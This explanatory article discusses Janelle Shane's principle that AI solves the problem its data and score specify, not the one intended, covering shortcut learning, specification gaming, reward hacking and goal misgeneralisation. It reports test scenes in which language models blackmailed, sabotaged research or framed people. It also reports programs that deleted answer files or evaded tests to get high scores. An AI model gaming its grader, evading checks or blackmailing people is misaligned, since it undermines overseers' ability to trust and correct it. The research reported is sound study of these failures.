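# Janelle Shane's principle that AI does not really understand the problem you want it to solve

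## What Shane's principle says and where it comes from

"AI does not really understand the problem you want it to solve" is the third of five "principles of AI weirdness" in Janelle Shane's popular-science book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019). It applies to machine learning, in which a program finds its own rules through trial and error instead of following rules written by hand. The makers supply examples and a measure of success, and the program solves whatever problem these define. Shane claims that this problem may differ from the one the makers had in mind, and that the program cannot detect the difference.

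Shane is an optics researcher with a doctorate in electrical engineering. According to Scientific American's *Please Don’t Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, she has also written the blog AI Weirdness since 2016, where she trains text generators on text such as recipes and pickup lines and posts the results.

Her five principles stand in the book's introduction, part of which the magazine Outlook Business reprinted as *The weird world of AI*. Slightly shortened, they run:

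1. The danger of AI is that it is not smart enough, and not that it is too smart.
2. AI has about the brainpower of a worm.
3. It does not really understand the problem you want it to solve.
4. But it will do exactly what you tell it to, or at least try.
5. And it will take the path of least resistance.

The third and fourth are consistent, though they look contradictory. A program can do exactly what people tell it without understanding what they want, because the problem they specify can differ from the one they intend. The intended problem is the one the makers want solved. The specified problem is the one that the training data and the score define. Training data are the examples from which a system learns, and the score is the number that training increases (an objective, a reward function or a fitness function, depending on the method). People "tell" a learning program the specified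 problem, so it works on that one and solves the intended problem only where the two coincide.

The fifth principle explains why the problem an AI solves so often differs from the intended one. Many different rules can do well on the same data and the same score, and training tends to settle on one that is easy to reach. A rule that does well on the data or the score without solving the intended problem is a shortcut. Shane suspected that one image-captioning program had learned to spot green fields instead of sheep, and simulated robots that were supposed to walk have grown into tall towers and fallen over. Asked in VentureBeat's *Janelle Shane explains AI with weirdness and humor in book form* how people could check a system's output, she combined the third and fifth principles, advising people to "never trust it to know what you asked it" and never to trust it not to take a shortcut.

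### From a lecture to a book

Shane heard the stories behind the principle long before she had a list. In 2002, as a new undergraduate at Michigan State University, she attended a lecture by Erik Goodman on evolutionary algorithms, which randomly vary many candidate solutions and breed from those with the best scores. She retold one of his cases in *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, a 2020 interview in Penumbric. Some chemists wanted to find the most stable arrangement of atoms in a molecule, which is the one with the lowest energy. The algorithm found a very stable arrangement by putting all the atoms at a single point in space, since nobody had told it that this was against the rules. In another story, which she told Gizmodo in November 2019, a lens system worked very well on paper but included a lens 50 feet thick.

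Shane's April 2018 post on AI Weirdness, "When algorithms surprise us", collected more cases of this kind, many of them from the paper *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. A programmer may think an algorithm is doing well, she wrote, "only to look closer and discover it's solved an entirely different problem". She ended with a joke that already contained the idea of the path of least resistance. Killing all humans is very hard, she joked, so if baking a delicious cake would solve the same problem, machine learning will go with the cake. Shane made no claim in the post about how intelligent the algorithms are. She attributed the trouble to flaws and gaps in the problems people set, and told programmers to be careful.

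Shane added the worm comparison a year later, in her TED conference talk in April 2019. According to the transcript on Amara, a subtitling site, she began by describing how a group of middle-school coders collected more than 1,600 ice cream flavours and trained an algorithm to invent new ones. It produced "Pumpkin Trash Break" and "Strawberry Cream Disease". She asked whether the AI was trying to kill us or trying to do what people had asked. She answered that real AI is nowhere near smart enough to rebel, because it has roughly the computing power of an earthworm, or at most a honeybee. The danger, she said, is that "it's going to do exactly what we ask it to do".

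By then Shane had nearly finished the book, which took her two years to write and came out that November. The book is also more precise than her 2018 blog post about what the algorithm is given to solve. In the post, she wrote that the programmer gives the algorithm "the problem to be solved", as though the problem itself could be handed over. In the book's first chapter, she wrote that in many cases "our example data is the problem", which means that whatever the examples leave out or include by accident becomes part of what the algorithm has to solve.

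### How a program learns to tell knock-knock jokes

The same chapter explains machine learning using the example of making up knock-knock jokes, a task that a programmer could approach in two ways. These jokes have a fixed form. One person knocks, the other asks who is there, the first gives a name, the second repeats it with "who?", and the first replies with a pun on the name.

For a traditional, rules-based program, the programmer works out this formula herself. Only the name and the punchline vary, so she writes a list of names with a punchline for each. Harry, for instance, goes with "Harry up, it's cold out here!" To get jokes that aren't on the list, she can let the program replace the cold with something else, such as an attack by eels. She might also add rules for rhyme and pronunciation. However clever the rules become, she is still telling the computer exactly how to do the job.

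A learning program gets none of this. Shane gave hers a file of existing knock-knock jokes, a stock of letters and punctuation marks to build with, and an instruction that amounted to "make more of these". Then she went to get coffee. Training ran through a loop:

1. *Guess.* The program puts out some characters. At the start they are random.
2. *Compare.* Training checks the guess against the characters that the jokes in the file really contain. How close it came is the score.
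3. *Adjust.* Training changes the program's internal settings a little, so that the next guess will come closer. The changes stay small because Shane did not want the program to memorise each new piece of text.
4. *Repeat.* The program moves on to the next batch of jokes.

After the first round of training, the program produced almost nothing but the letter k and spaces, which is right some of the time. Later it learned that "o" often comes before "ck" and filled its lines with "Whock". Within minutes it had learned the two opening lines and used them every time, but the rest of the joke took longer. When it reached a joke about a cow with no lips, whose punchline is a string of mooing o's, it began to end every joke that way. Eventually it learned the whole structure and produced jokes that were correct in form, mostly senseless and often half copied from the file.

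One of the program's knock-knock jokes was new and worked. The caller gives his name as Alec, and the punchline is "Alec- Knock Knock jokes", which sounds like "I like knock-knock jokes" when read aloud. Shane wrote that the program had "almost definitely not" begun to understand puns, because the file was so small. She credited luck, like that of monkeys typing at random until they produce Shakespeare.

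Shane wanted jokes that people would find funny, but none of the four steps includes this wish. Training looks for the settings θ that give the highest value of S(θ, D), where D is the training data and S is the score. The formula has no term for what she wanted. Her intention affects training only through the file she picks and the way she decides to measure success. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *For Better Or Weirder* (2019), Shane gave the example of training a program on pickup lines. She said that, as far as the program knows, the file could be a grocery list in Finnish. If she loads her cookie recipes by mistake, it learns cookies, "because it doesn't know I want pickup lines now". When she changed the file, the method that had produced the jokes also produced bird species (the Yucatan Jungle-Duck) and a recipe for Basic Clam Frosting.

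Other kinds of machine learning guess, score and adjust in different ways. An evolutionary algorithm may not need a file of examples. Each candidate solution is a guess, the score determines which candidates leave offspring, and the offspring vary at random instead of being adjusted deliberately. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. A chess program can learn this way from millions of games against itself, with a win as the reward. In both cases, the makers express what they want entirely through the score or reward.

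A language model is first trained to predict text, as the joke program was, but on a vastly larger scale. Its makers then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The early model that Shane used for the Science Friday interview had been through only the first stage. OpenAI had trained it on what she described as a couple of billion pages of internet text, and when she gave it a list of the programme's past topics, it continued with "pigeon foes" and "horse cobra". Models like this write so fluently that it is easy to miss the gap between predicting text and solving the problem the user has in mind. Shane told Penumbric that when one was asked how many eyes a horse has, it answered "three", two in front and one in back. Training had rewarded it for predicting the next characters, with no separate reward for giving a true answer.

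### Two readings of "does not understand"

Shane's principle can mean two things, and in 2019 she meant both.

On the weak reading, the system gets only data and a score, and these define a different problem from the one people intended. The clearest example in the TED talk is a program that Shane trained on a list of existing paint colour names, which produced names such as "Turdly" and "Suffer". She thought she had asked for nice paint names, but she said she had really asked the program to imitate the letter combinations in the list, and it did. The list contained no information about what words mean or which ones to avoid for paint. The book makes the same point about hiring. A company that trains a program on its managers' past choices is asking for people those managers would have liked, whatever it believes it is asking for. On this reading, "understand" hardly describes the program.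 The people who set the problem made the mistake, and a more capable program trained on the same list for the same score would face the same problem.

On the strong reading, the system lacks the capacity to grasp the intention, even if someone tries to convey it. Shane put this most plainly to Gizmodo, saying that people who hear a description of a problem will understand it or at least ask questions, whereas an AI "isn't smart enough to understand the contents of what you're asking for". On Science Friday, the host brought up the Uber self-driving car that had killed a pedestrian and said its software did not allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Shane replied that a human might have had the common sense to see that this was a bad directive and question it. A line from her book that Derek Sivers copied into his reading notes makes the same point more generally, that AIs "lack the contextual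 knowledge" to see when people would have preferred another solution.

Near the end of her TED talk, Shane said that AI, "with its tiny little worm brain", does not really understand what people are trying to ask, which makes the third principle a consequence of the second. According to Next Big Idea Club's guide to the book, the networks in Shane's own experiments had about as many artificial neurons as a worm has real ones, and the largest networks then in existence had only enough to surpass a honeybee. But an artificial neuron is a small piece of software that does very simple arithmetic, and Shane herself complained to Penumbric that people count neurons while ignoring how much more goes on inside a living one. She concluded that the counts make the machines look more capable than they are. The same difference means that a neuron count cannot settle what a network is able to understand.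 Her examples of programs that failed to question a bad instruction are more direct evidence.

Shane still drew a large conclusion from the strong reading. She wrote in the first chapter that stories in which AI refuses orders or decides to kill everyone depend on critical thinking and "a humanlike understanding of the world", which AI would not have for the foreseeable future. She cited the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overcrowding on Mars. On Science Friday she agreed with researchers who did not expect AI to become smarter than people in our lifetimes, and added, "Probably not even close." The weak reading could not support any of this, because the fact that a system was set the wrong problem is not evidence of how capable it is or its successors will be.

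A person given the joke program's task, with the same file and a mark for each character guessed correctly, would see at once that these were jokes and could work out what somebody probably wanted them for. The program could not, and the strong reading is about this difference. But the person's marks would still depend only on the characters, so knowing the purpose would raise her score only where it helped her guess the next one. That is the weak reading, and it holds however much she understands.

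Shane told Gizmodo that she wanted the book to still be true in five or ten years, so she looked for behaviour that had persisted since the early days of the field. The weak reading fits that aim because it describes how training works for networks of any size. The strong reading describes what networks could do in 2019 and adds a forecast, so better networks could prove it wrong. Her joke program could not have been used to test one reading against the other, because she had no way to tell it in words what a joke was for.

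## How training examples can set the wrong problem

Suppose someone training a program to detect sheep in photographs collects 500 pictures of sheep on grass and 500 with neither sheep nor grass, and scores the program on how many it labels correctly. (The example and its numbers are invented.) A program that answers "sheep" whenever there is a sheep, as intended, gets all 1,000 right, but so does one that answers "sheep" whenever there is grass. The scoring therefore does not favor the intended rule. The program will probably learn the grass rule, because a patch of green is much easier to detect than an animal that may be facing away or half hidden behind another. The usual precaution of holding some pictures back for a final test does not help if they come from the same collection, because the grass rule gets those right too.

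Now suppose she notices the problem and adds 20 pictures of empty green fields. The grass rule gets all 20 wrong, and its accuracy falls to 1,000 out of 1,020, or about 98%. Learning what a sheep looks like therefore raises the score by only about two percentage points. With n empty fields the grass rule scores 1,000/(1,000 + n), so she would need about 111 of them to bring its accuracy down to 90%. The grass rule would also fail on every picture of a sheep in a kitchen, but she has no such pictures, so her score doesn't reflect this. Systems trained by reinforcement learning can fail in a similar way, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

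Shane came across what looked like a real case in a Microsoft product that tags and captions pictures users submit. It did well on clouds and subway trains, but it reported sheep in lush green landscapes that had none. When she tried pictures of sheep in other settings, the program tended to label sheep in cars or living rooms as dogs or cats, and sheep on leashes as dogs. It labeled goats in trees as giraffes. In the book she wrote that she "couldn't know for sure" what its rules were, but could guess at some, such as that green grass means sheep and that fur in a car or a kitchen means a cat. In an earlier post on AI Weirdness, she had stated that the program had "learned to recognize grass instead". The book's version is better because she inferred the rule from the program's outputs. These are good evidence that the surroundings affected the labels, but they don't show that the program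 ignored the animals altogether.

Examples can also leave out what matters or contain too little of it. Shane's list of paint names, for instance, included no rejected ones. She also imagines a network that sorts sandwiches, only a handful of which are good in every thousand, and explains that it can reach 99.9% accuracy by rejecting them all. The arithmetic is the same as for the 20 empty fields, since even a perfect judge of sandwiches would score only a tenth of a percentage point higher. Her remedy is to filter the training sandwiches until good and bad ones are about equally common. She warns of the same imbalance in medical imaging, where perhaps one cell among hundreds is abnormal. But the remedy also changes the specified problem. Melanomas, the deadliest skin cancers, are far rarer than harmless moles in any real population, and *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (Bissoto,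 Fornaciali and colleagues, 2019) points out that rebalancing the training pictures can make a network raise too many false alarms.

### The skin-cancer "ruler detector"

Shane's best-known example of a shortcut also involves skin cancer. The book describes a team at Stanford that trained an AI to tell healthy skin from cancer and found that they had "inadvertently trained a ruler detector instead", because many of the tumours had been photographed next to rulers. The summary on Science Friday's page makes the stronger claim that the tumours "always" have a ruler next to them.

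Writers usually trace the story to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a short reply to two letters about the promise and pitfalls of such tools. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018), which took the case from a list kept by the researcher Victoria Krakovna, gave a milder version, in which the network rated lesions photographed with rulers as more likely to be cancerous. That is different from claiming that the network was a ruler detector, which would ignore the skin and never find cancer in a picture without a ruler. A network that gives some weight to rulers may still be good at diagnosis.

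Julia Winkler and colleagues measured how large such effects can be, using commercial networks approved for medical use. They worked with close-up pictures of 130 lesions, of which 23 were melanomas and 107 were harmless moles. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), they photographed each lesion before and after marking the skin with violet surgical ink, and then cropped the ink out. For a second study, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, digitally added the scale bars of six different rulers to pictures of the same number of melanomas and moles. Converted from percentages into lesions, the results were:

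| Pictures | Melanomas caught (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, no ink | 22 | 17 |
| 2019, ink on the skin | 23 | 58 |
| 2019, ink cropped out | 23 | 3 |
| 2021, no scale bar | 20 | 13 |
| 2021, the four scale bars that raised false alarms | 20 to 22 | 60 to 107 |

Without a scale bar, the network in the 2021 study correctly classified most melanomas and most harmless moles, and two of the six scale bars made no significant difference to its false alarms. With the worst scale bar, however, it flagged every harmless mole. The book's description of a ruler detector is therefore too strong for this network, though it nearly fits how the network behaved when that scale bar was in the picture. Stanford's network was a different one, and these figures don't show how heavily it relied on rulers. It is safer to say that rulers pushed its ratings towards cancer.

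Winkler's group could say only that a predominance of ink in the melanoma pictures used for training "may have induced" the association, because the training pictures are proprietary. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) created such an imbalance on purpose. They took a public collection of skin pictures, removed the harmless lesions with ink on them and duplicated the melanomas with ink on them, then did much the same with rulers. Networks trained on the skewed collections showed biases similar to those that Winkler's group had measured. So an imbalance in the examples is enough to produce the effect, whether or not it caused the effect in the commercial product.

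### Four warning signs in a hiring program

In Shane's longest example, a start-up offers to identify the job candidates likely to perform best by analysing short video interviews. Shane describes four warning signs that the result will be a disaster.

The first is that judging candidates is too hard a problem. People struggle to tell an excited candidate from a good actor, and a program also struggles with jokes, tone and cultural references. If its training examples date from last year, it may mark a candidate down for mentioning this week's news.

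The second is that the program solves a different problem from the one its makers had in mind. In the earlier hiring example, it selects people the managers would have liked. Shane notes that in the United States, résumés with white-male-sounding names are more likely to lead to interviews, other things being equal, and that hiring managers who are women or members of minorities tend to share this preference.

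Third, the program can take shortcuts. If the past choices favoured white men, preferring white men is much easier than weighing what a candidate says. And if the company filmed all its successful candidates with one camera, the program could identify them from the camera details in the video file.

The fourth sign is flawed data. A program that perfectly imitated flawed decisions would reproduce their flaws. Shane adds that the first three signs are usually evidence of problems with the data too.

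The camera and the preference for white men need different remedies. The camera is a shortcut of the same kind as the grass, and adding a few successful candidates filmed with another camera would weaken it. But if the managers really preferred white men, the labels record that preference accurately. More interviews judged by the same managers would only reinforce it, and a program that reproduced it would be marked correct when tested against their decisions. The company would have to change what it asks the program to predict.

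Training can also exaggerate a pattern in the examples. Shane describes a set of pictures of people cooking in which 33% of the cooks were men, but the program trained on it labelled only 16% as men. When a picture is unclear, guessing "woman" is right about two times in three, so it improves the score, much as rejecting every sandwich does. Several companies were already selling the kind of screening in the hiring example when the book came out. Shane has also described how Amazon gave up on a résumé sorter that had learned from past hires to avoid résumés containing the word "women's".

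### Tests that break the link

Separating two things that always appeared together in training can expose a shortcut. Shane did this informally when she looked at fields without sheep and sheep without fields. Winkler's group did it strictly by changing only the ink or the ruler around a lesion, so any change in the diagnosis had to come from the ink or the ruler.

Bissoto and colleagues instead trained and tested networks on pictures in which a black box hid the lesion and about 70% of the image, leaving nothing a dermatologist could use. They measured the chance that a network ranks a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion, which is 50% for blind guessing. On one large collection, the networks scored 86% with whole pictures and 71% with the box, according to a table in the later paper *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020). In a separate study,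 157 German dermatologists scored 67% on whole pictures, but they judged a different set of 100, so the comparison is loose. The networks' 71% shows that the collection contains a usable shortcut. A network trained on whole pictures might not rely on it, though, because it could also learn from the lesion.

The shortcut itself was harder to identify. For the 2020 paper, Bissoto and colleagues labeled nearly 3,500 pictures by hand for seven possible shortcuts, including rulers, ink, hair and dark corners. None was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. They wrote that the networks might have combined many weak clues, but thought it more probable that the networks used cues that are hard to find, such as slight differences in equipment that people cannot see. Later writers have been less cautious. *CAMEO* (2026), which presents a system for diagnosing skin conditions, cites the hidden-lesion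 experiments as implicating rulers, ink, hair and frame borders.

Once researchers suspect that a network relies on a particular feature, they can test for that reliance or reduce it. Bissoto's group built "trap sets", in which the suspected feature goes with cancer in the training pictures and with harmless lesions in the test pictures, so that a network relying on it does badly. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei reduced the ink and ruler biases considerably by adding a second part to the network that tried to detect the ink or the ruler, and training the rest of the network to make that detection fail. But someone first had to label every ruler by hand. Both methods require a person to think of the feature first, so a network that passes may still be using one that nobody has considered.

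Examining how a network reaches its answer can reveal some cases where it has learned to solve the wrong problem. Shane describes researchers who checked which parts of a picture their program used to recognise a tench, a kind of fish. It was using human fingers, because so many photographs of tench show anglers holding up their catch. *More than skin deep* (Allen School, 2024) describes an audit of melanoma classifiers that identified the pinkness of the surrounding skin as a factor in their decisions. One classifier's output also changed with the colour temperature of the image.

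Such methods still depend on people to recognise a clue as irrelevant, and some also start from a list of suspicious features. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports a unit inside a skin-lesion network that responds to scale bars and counts slightly more towards "melanoma", but its list came from earlier work. The pictures that highlight what a network is using can mislead too. The heat maps in *CAMEO* kept picking out a ruler in the corner, which the paper attributes to the method's strong response to sharp edges. A highlighted ruler may therefore reflect how the heat map is made more than what the network uses.

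### Training on cases like the test

Examples meant to teach a language model good behaviour raise the same difficulty. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests put a model in fictional scenes where it works on its own towards a goal and could achieve it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did such things 22% of the time.

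The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 similar scenes in which the assistant always declined the temptation. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Using responses that also reasoned about ethics and values lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this text lowered it to about 1%. But training on scenes like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

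The sheep example explains part of this. Scenes in which the assistant behaves well fit the rules "behave well" and "behave well in scenes like these" equally well. But the sheep example does not explain why the first attempt improved results on the test itself so little, since a shortcut should have worked well there.

A set of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice worked better. It matched the best result on the test with a twenty-eighth of the text, and did best in the broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate was 19%. In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were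 not specifically about blackmail.

More varied training also helped. Nearly all of the original safety training was plain conversation, rather like a set of sheep photos all taken on grass, but in the test the model acted through software tools. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the conversations, the model improved faster on the test, even though the conversations never required the tools.

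Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some of these methods work. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenes like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had also changed other parts of the training, so the difference may have other causes. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing, but the researchers could not rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover.

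## How a score can set the wrong problem

Suppose programmers want an evolutionary algorithm to produce simulated creatures that jump. The program tests bodies made of blocks in a physics simulation, scores each one and breeds from the best. After many rounds, the population consists of whichever bodies scored best among those tried. The program selects them by score alone and never checks separately whether they jump.

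Take three invented bodies. The jumper is 0.3 m tall and clears 0.5 m. The tower is 5 m tall and stands still. The kicker stands on a leg 3 m long, tips over and swings its foot up to 3 m while the rest of its body drops to the ground. Ignoring the thickness of the blocks, three possible scores give:

| Body | Height of the highest block | Height of the block that started lowest | Height of the body's lowest point |
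|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper | 0.8 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Tower | 5 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Kicker | 3 m | 3 m | 0 m |

The tower wins easily under the first score. The makers might fix this by measuring the block that started lowest, since a tower's lowest block never leaves the ground. The tower then scores zero, but the kicker beats the jumper six to one. The jumper wins only under the third score, because the other two bodies always have some part touching the ground.

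The tower is also easier to evolve than a jump. A body that is one block taller immediately scores a little more, so the population can reach a height of 5 m one mutation at a time. A jump needs several joints to push at the right moment, and most partial versions gain nothing. The third score works for these three bodies, but a tall creature with light legs could score well on it without jumping. It could pull its legs up faster than it fell, so that its lowest point was briefly well off the ground.

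The example simplifies a real case from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Peter Krcah scored his creatures on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. He got creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, and occasionally a motionless tower. He then scored them on the height reached by the block that had started lowest, and some creatures improved their scores almost tenfold. When he watched them, he saw that they had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and somersaulted, which carried the foot high into the air.

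In her 2018 post on AI Weirdness, Shane wrote that Krcah's first score measured the height of the tallest block, and she described the somersault as a can-can kick. Her error about the score hardly matters, since a tower also has a high centre of gravity. But she left out that the first score had also produced real jumpers.

### Four more cases and how Shane retold them

In work from 1994, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movements, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some adding a somersault to travel farther. He stopped this by giving each creature time to topple before he started measuring. Shane's account matches this, except that her robot "assembled itself into a tall tower", whereas in Sims's experiment selection made the creatures taller over many generations.

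The sorting case comes from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code and scoring each version by how many tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because nothing in it was out of order. Shane wrote that the algorithm learned to delete the list, which sounds more destructive than what happened. A different GenProg experiment, which she described separately and correctly, did involve a deletion. Its score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. After one program deleted those files, it and all the others received perfect scores.

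Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, had described the sorting repair five years earlier. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) also describes a small web server with a security hole in the function that receives data from visitors. When Weimer gave GenProg five tests, it removed the function. Adding a sixth test led to a good repair, and more tests also improved the sorting repair. He expressed the quality of a repair as the minimum of the quality of the technique and the quality of the tests, so a better search cannot make up for poor tests. He advised test writers to ask whether an empty program could pass their tests.

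Robert Feldt wanted software to brake an aircraft landing on a carrier, where the plane's hook catches a cable attached to two drums. The braking had to be quick but gentle on the plane, the cable and the pilot. He almost immediately got solutions that seemed nearly perfect, even for heavy bombers. They created a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulation recorded no stress. Shane notes that the force would kill the pilot, and her account is nearly the same, except that she says the force registered as very small rather than zero.

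The tic-tac-toe player was a neural network that one team evolved and entered in a 1997 tournament in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin. The game was five in a row on an unlimited board, and the network could choose squares extremely far away. When it did, the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. Lehman and colleagues write that this led to "a lot of wins", while in Shane's version the program won all its games.

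Her changes make the stories neater, but in each case the program still earned a high score by doing something its makers had not thought to rule out.

### Closing the loopholes

One more test or a short delay fixed some of these scores, but others were harder to fix. The story Shane heard as a student, about atoms piled onto a single point, apparently comes from William Punch's work with physicists on carbon. The physicists then corrected their model, but the next run found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

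Charles Ofria needed several attempts to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds still rose, because the test always supplied the same inputs and organisms evolved that stopped replicating when they received them. He then varied the inputs, but organisms evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their replication. One that did such a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Finally he compared each organism's speed with that of its ancestors as the experiment ran, and this worked. The organisms that evaded the earlier tests didn't need to understand them, because the filter kept any that happened not to replicate faster while being tested.

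The collection by Lehman and colleagues doesn't show how common such failures are. They asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as "greatest hits". Nobody counted the experiments in which a simple score worked as planned. Many of the 32 are not failures, either. In one, a team looked for fast ways for a six-legged robot to walk with its feet on the ground for different shares of the time. The team assumed that the robot couldn't walk without its feet touching the ground, but the simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows, which was a valid answer. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. The paper's 50-odd contributors may well know this from experience, but anecdotes chosen because they are surprising can prove only that these things are possible. They suggest a survey to measure how often researchers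 are surprised.

### Specification gaming

In April 2018, the month of Shane's post, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna published *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018), a list of cases gathered from several existing collections, and invited readers to send more. A later copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, credits Shane alongside Lehman and colleagues for four entries, including the falling tower and the somersaulting jumper. It also includes cases from outside simulation. In one, a person connected a neural network to a Roomba vacuum cleaner, rewarding it for speed and penalising it for hitting things with its bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers at the back.

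By 2020 the list had about 60 examples. That year, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published *Specification gaming*, which defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their main example resembles the jumping robots. A robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down instead.

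Specification gaming is defined partly by what the makers intended, so nobody can identify it from the behaviour and the score alone. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and helped to win a game. They place Move 37 and the flipped block at two ends of a spectrum and see no objective way to tell where one kind of solution becomes the other.

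Krakovna and colleagues also blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which agrees with the weak reading of Shane's principle. They argue that a flawed score can do more harm as algorithms improve. A poor algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and settle for something close to what the makers wanted, while a very good one finds the loophole. If they are right, this is hard to reconcile with the view that wrong solutions come from a lack of intelligence.

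### When raising a proxy can lower the true reward

The height of a block is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the makers really want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues worked out when a proxy leaves room for this kind of failure. Reward hacking is specification gaming in which a system exploits flaws in its reward or in the way it is graded. For any behaviour b, let P(b) be the total proxy reward that b earns on average, and T(b) the total true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two behaviours a and b with

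P(b) > P(a) and T(b) < T(a).

A change in behaviour can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, as switching from the jumper to the tower does under the first score.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If it earns reward for both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is not hackable. Some changes make no difference to the owner, but none raises the proxy while leaving the owner worse off.

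This second proxy is safe only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. It can fail if the robot acts at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so nine days out of ten, earns 0.9 and is worth 0.9. Switching from the first robot to the second raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

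Skalse and colleagues proved that this is general. If a system can choose among all stochastic policies (rules of behaviour that may involve chance), a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. They assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a true reward that is not constant. Total reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. If the proxy's weights differ enough from the true reward's to rank any two policies differently, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. Random behaviour makes such small changes possible. Restricting the system to policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not help. With a finite list of policies, however, some useful proxy is always unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward, as long as at least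 two policies on the list really differ.

The theorem is less alarming in practice than it sounds. It counts any loss, even a drop from 1 to 0.9, and includes pairs of policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues note that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, yet a policy that did so would make the dishwashing reward hackable, because it earns less on the proxy though it is worth far more. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and cite experiments in which deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. Krcah's first score was also hackable, and it still produced creatures that jumped. Their conclusion that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" therefore goes beyond the theorem, which rules out a guarantee of safety but doesn't show how often hacking occurs.

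### When the score is right and the goal is still wrong

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert in the same environment always took the right route, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the replacement just as skilfully and kept receiving negative reward.

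This is goal misgeneralisation. The agent's skills carried over to the new situation, but its goal was to follow the other agent. One way to tell this from specification gaming is to look at the score at the moment of failure. The falling tower had a high score while it failed to walk, so the score was at fault, whereas the follower's low score correctly reflected its mistake. The follower's failure came from its training situations, where following the expert and visiting the spheres in order always went together, much like grass and sheep in photographs.

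Goal misgeneralisation can also arise when a language model learns from examples in its prompt. Shah and colleagues showed the model Gopher ten exchanges in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When Gopher was then given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?"

The boundary between the two terms depends on how much counts as the specification. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment, so under their broad definition, an environment with only reliable experts is a flawed specification. The distinction doesn't affect Shane's principle, which covers flaws in both the training data and the score.

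### Language models and automatic checkers

Companies now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train language models to reason. The model attempts problems in mathematics, logic or programming, and an automatic checker rewards the answers that pass. The checker serves the same purpose as GenProg's tests. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the checker is too lenient.

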